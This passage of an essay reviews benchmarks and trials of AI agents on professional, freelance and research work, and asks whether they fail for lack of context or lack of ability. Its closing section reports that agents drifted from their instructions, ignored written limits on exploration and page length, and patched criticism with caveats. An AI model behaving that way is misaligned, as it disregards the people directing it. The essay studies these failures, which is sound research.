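Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They deleted details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. A fuller prompt helps, but GPT-5 could still have worked out some of the deleted details, because the data remained in the files. As with AM-Bench and LHAW, there are no human results for comparison.

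Models also lost comparisons for reasons unrelated to missing information. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions, and GPT-5 mainly because of formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and look at them before submitting. The share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt contained no facts about any particular task, so it mostly changed how often GPT-5 checked its work.

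The essay also says that everyday work is hard to automate because nobody can check it quickly. GDPval's figures give an idea of the cost. An expert took 109 minutes on average to review a model's work, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. Suppose the expert tries the model once and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough. With GPT-5, which needed about 5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time, the average is:

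5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That saves only 11% of the expert's time. If the success rate is 74% and the review time stays the same, the average falls to about 219 minutes, which saves nearly half. A better model can therefore save a lot of time even if checking its work doesn't get faster.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also gives agents a full brief, but the results are far worse. It uses 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, including animations, product designs, architectural plans and music. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours, though half took 11.5 hours or less. The freelancers supplied the briefs and input files, and the researchers checked that these were complete. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as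 good as the freelancer's.

The best agent in the first results, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of the eight-minute one specified in the brief. Others drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches. More background about the client wouldn't have prevented mistakes like these.

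Brand and Burnham compare the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| Test | Information supplied | Average time for a person | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Only what the task needs | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | What the task needs, among many irrelevant files | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Only what the task needs | 29 hours | 4% |

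Agents may score low on APEX-Agents partly because they have to find the right files. But its creators also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so we can't tell from the table how much the extra files lower the scores.

The kind of work is a better explanation than missing context for the 70-point gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Missing context can't explain the gap, because both benchmarks supply what the task needs. GDPval mostly asks for text and office documents, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects mostly ask for something to look at or listen to, which models are worse at producing. The early harnesses made this worse because they lacked much of the software that designers use and stopped after an hour.

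A project's length seems to matter less. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

The same update gives the latest scores, from mid-2026. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's leaderboard, ranks the same three models highest. In under a year, the best result rose from about 6 projects to about 38 with the briefs unchanged.

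Some of the improvement came from the harness. Agents now had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code with these additions, so the difference between them is probably due mostly to the model. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run.

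These results are strong evidence that ability still limits agents in design and multimedia work. The freelancers managed with the same briefs, although some may also have talked to their clients, which the files wouldn't show. A defender of the essay could object that the judges apply standards the briefs don't state, but an AI model could learn some of these in training, without knowing anything about the client. For one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than those of earlier AI models, but the Center for AI Safety considered it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. A jeweller wouldn't need a client to mention the prongs, because how they should look is general knowledge in the trade.

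Newer models have also improved on professional work, but they still fail more than half the tasks on some tests. The leaderboards that accompany Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* include several other tests of such work. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks with checkable results, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 46.9%. On MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of 101 tasks in Codex but 7.9% in ChatGPT.

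### Programmers who know the code

None of these tests measures how much it helps to have worked somewhere for years. The research group METR came closer with a trial in early 2025 of 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. When they used AI, they mostly worked in the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

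METR's paper *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. METR thought one likely reason was that the tools lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of their projects. In line with this, AI slowed them down more on tasks they already knew well. The developers also often had to correct or throw away the tools' code, which could be due to missing context or to weak models.

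Familiarity with the code can matter a lot even when no AI is involved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, another METR paper from 2025, reports a smaller comparison in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code. The agents' success rates were more consistent with the contractors' times than with the maintainers'.

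This could explain why agents impress some programmers and annoy others. Suppose an agent can do a job that would take a contractor five hours. By METR's ratios, a maintainer would finish the same job in 17 minutes to an hour. The agent saves the contractor most of a day, but the maintainer may spend longer explaining the job and checking the result than doing it.

The comparison is good evidence for the essay's argument, because competent people were also slow when they lacked local knowledge. But it covered few tasks, and the contractors may have been less skilled as well as less familiar with the code. It also doesn't show that someone could write down what the maintainers know. Developers have tried this with context files, which haven't clearly raised success rates.

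METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original group finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others left out tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial probably missed some of the largest speedups.

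If the change for the original group is real, better tools turned a loss into a gain for these people, even though they still knew far more about their projects than any agent did. Lacking tacit knowledge would then be a handicap that more capable agents can partly overcome.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks the essay's remedy of better briefs misses the main problem. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, from June 2025, he describes spending about 100 hours trying to get language models to help with jobs such as editing transcripts. They did each job moderately well but didn't get better at it. He argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise.

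He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one, who has never played either. However good the instructions become, nobody will learn the saxophone from them. On this view, even a perfect brief can't replace six months in a job, because much of what people learn in that time is never written down.

People usually reply that an agent can learn without changing its weights, by keeping notes, searching a memory of past work or reading the whole history in a long context window. Patel's own experience partly supports this. He found that a model helping him write an essay gave much better suggestions after he had corrected it for a while, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Keeping the session would seem to solve the problem.

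But a session can't grow forever. If an agent reads and writes 20,000 tokens a day, a context window of a million tokens fills up in 50 working days. After that, only part of the session can be kept, and Patel doubts that a written summary can preserve what the model learned, especially outside programming.

Continual Learning Bench tests how well the substitutes work. It has 301 tasks in six series. In one series, the agent fixes a succession of problems in the same codebase, and in another it plays poker against an opponent with habits it can exploit. Each system does the series once with its experience carried forward and once with its memory wiped after every task. Its gain is the difference between the two scores, which Snorkel AI scales so that 1 would mean experience had raised the system from its memoryless score to a reference ceiling.

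The leaderboard lists GPT-5.4 with five ways of keeping its experience, so the methods can be compared on the same model. Reward is the system's overall performance, also scaled against the ceiling.

| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tasks left in the context | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18.34 |
| A notepad | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14.28 |
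| ACE, which builds up written strategies | 0.066 | 0.077 | $62.75 |
| The Codex harness | 0.057 | 0.120 | $27.21 |

Every system on the leaderboard did better with its experience than without it, so the reply to Patel is right that agents can learn something on the job with fixed weights. But the largest gain, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 0.241, less than a quarter of the way to the ceiling. Specialised memory tools didn't beat leaving the earlier tasks in the context, at least on reward. Mem0 gained more but started from a lower score. A notepad did help Gemini 3.1 Pro, raising its gain from 0.036 to 0.081.

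A more capable model doesn't necessarily learn more from experience. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 0.195, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. There are no human scores yet, so a gain of 0.241 could be poor or fairly good. The leaderboard also doesn't include the best models of December 2026.

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with Patel's argument, because the model learned each game's rules as it played, without any change to its weights. But a game responds to every move. A new employee may wait weeks to hear that a report was too long, and may have to infer it from a colleague's expression.

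Patel's argument also changes who is responsible for missing context. A new employee lacks it too, and nobody blames them in the first week. But if an agent still lacks it after six months of corrections, the model or its harness is at fault rather than the brief, because it has failed to retain information the person supplied.

### OpenAI's research tasks

AI companies can give their own agents better access to context than most employers can, because their work is already recorded in code, logs and documents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure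 rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

Success rates don't show why agents fail. The measure counts only work that agents finish without help, so an agent that needs one fact from a colleague fails just as one that writes broken code does. An employee who asked a colleague for that fact would usually still get credit for the work. So some of the remaining 54% may be tasks where the agent needed only a little more context.

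Either explanation could also account for the difference between the two types of work. Someone monitoring a training run mostly watches for known warning signs in data the system already records. Code for the serving system has to be fast and reliable on particular hardware, which takes more engineering skill and perhaps more knowledge of how the company's systems behave. OpenAI could distinguish between the two explanations by giving agents an experienced engineer's notes on the serving system and rerunning the failed tasks.

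The improvement since March suggests, though not conclusively, that the models' ability had been holding the agents back. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those seven months, and its researchers probably didn't become twice as good at writing briefs. Better harnesses and internal documentation may also have contributed, and researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

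The clearest account of why agents fail at open-ended work is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the two rejected projects mentioned earlier. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed in a way that could mislead a model. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

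The agents needed almost no help with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five weaknesses:

- The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable paper needs.
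- They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.
- They didn't return to better ideas after reaching a dead end.
- They used their time and money badly.
- They gradually stopped following their instructions.

Missing context explains little of this. Both agents proposed hypotheses similar to those the human researchers had started with, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent used even half of its budget for running the model, though both could see how much was left. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, running onto a tenth page.

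The agents also had good information about what was wrong with their papers. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This copy never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. In the second paper, the agent tested six statistics and concluded that no useful signal existed. The copy pointed out that six tests couldn't establish this, and the human reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the agent's reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

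The agents may have lacked a subtler kind of tacit knowledge. The AI reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. Researchers learn which objections will get a paper rejected partly from years of rejections and conversations with colleagues, and this isn't written on the review form. Better guidance on priorities might have helped. But the agents had already disregarded simple written rules about exploration and length, so there is little reason to think they would have reliably followed subtler ones.

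GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a different model and harness, showed nearly all the same weaknesses on one of the questions, so a fault in the original harness is unlikely to explain them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and that the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The original researchers had also spent months on their questions, and nobody gave another human team six days to answer them, so the scores can't show that the agents did worse than people would have in the same time. Still, a competent team would probably have used more of its time and money and kept to nine pages.
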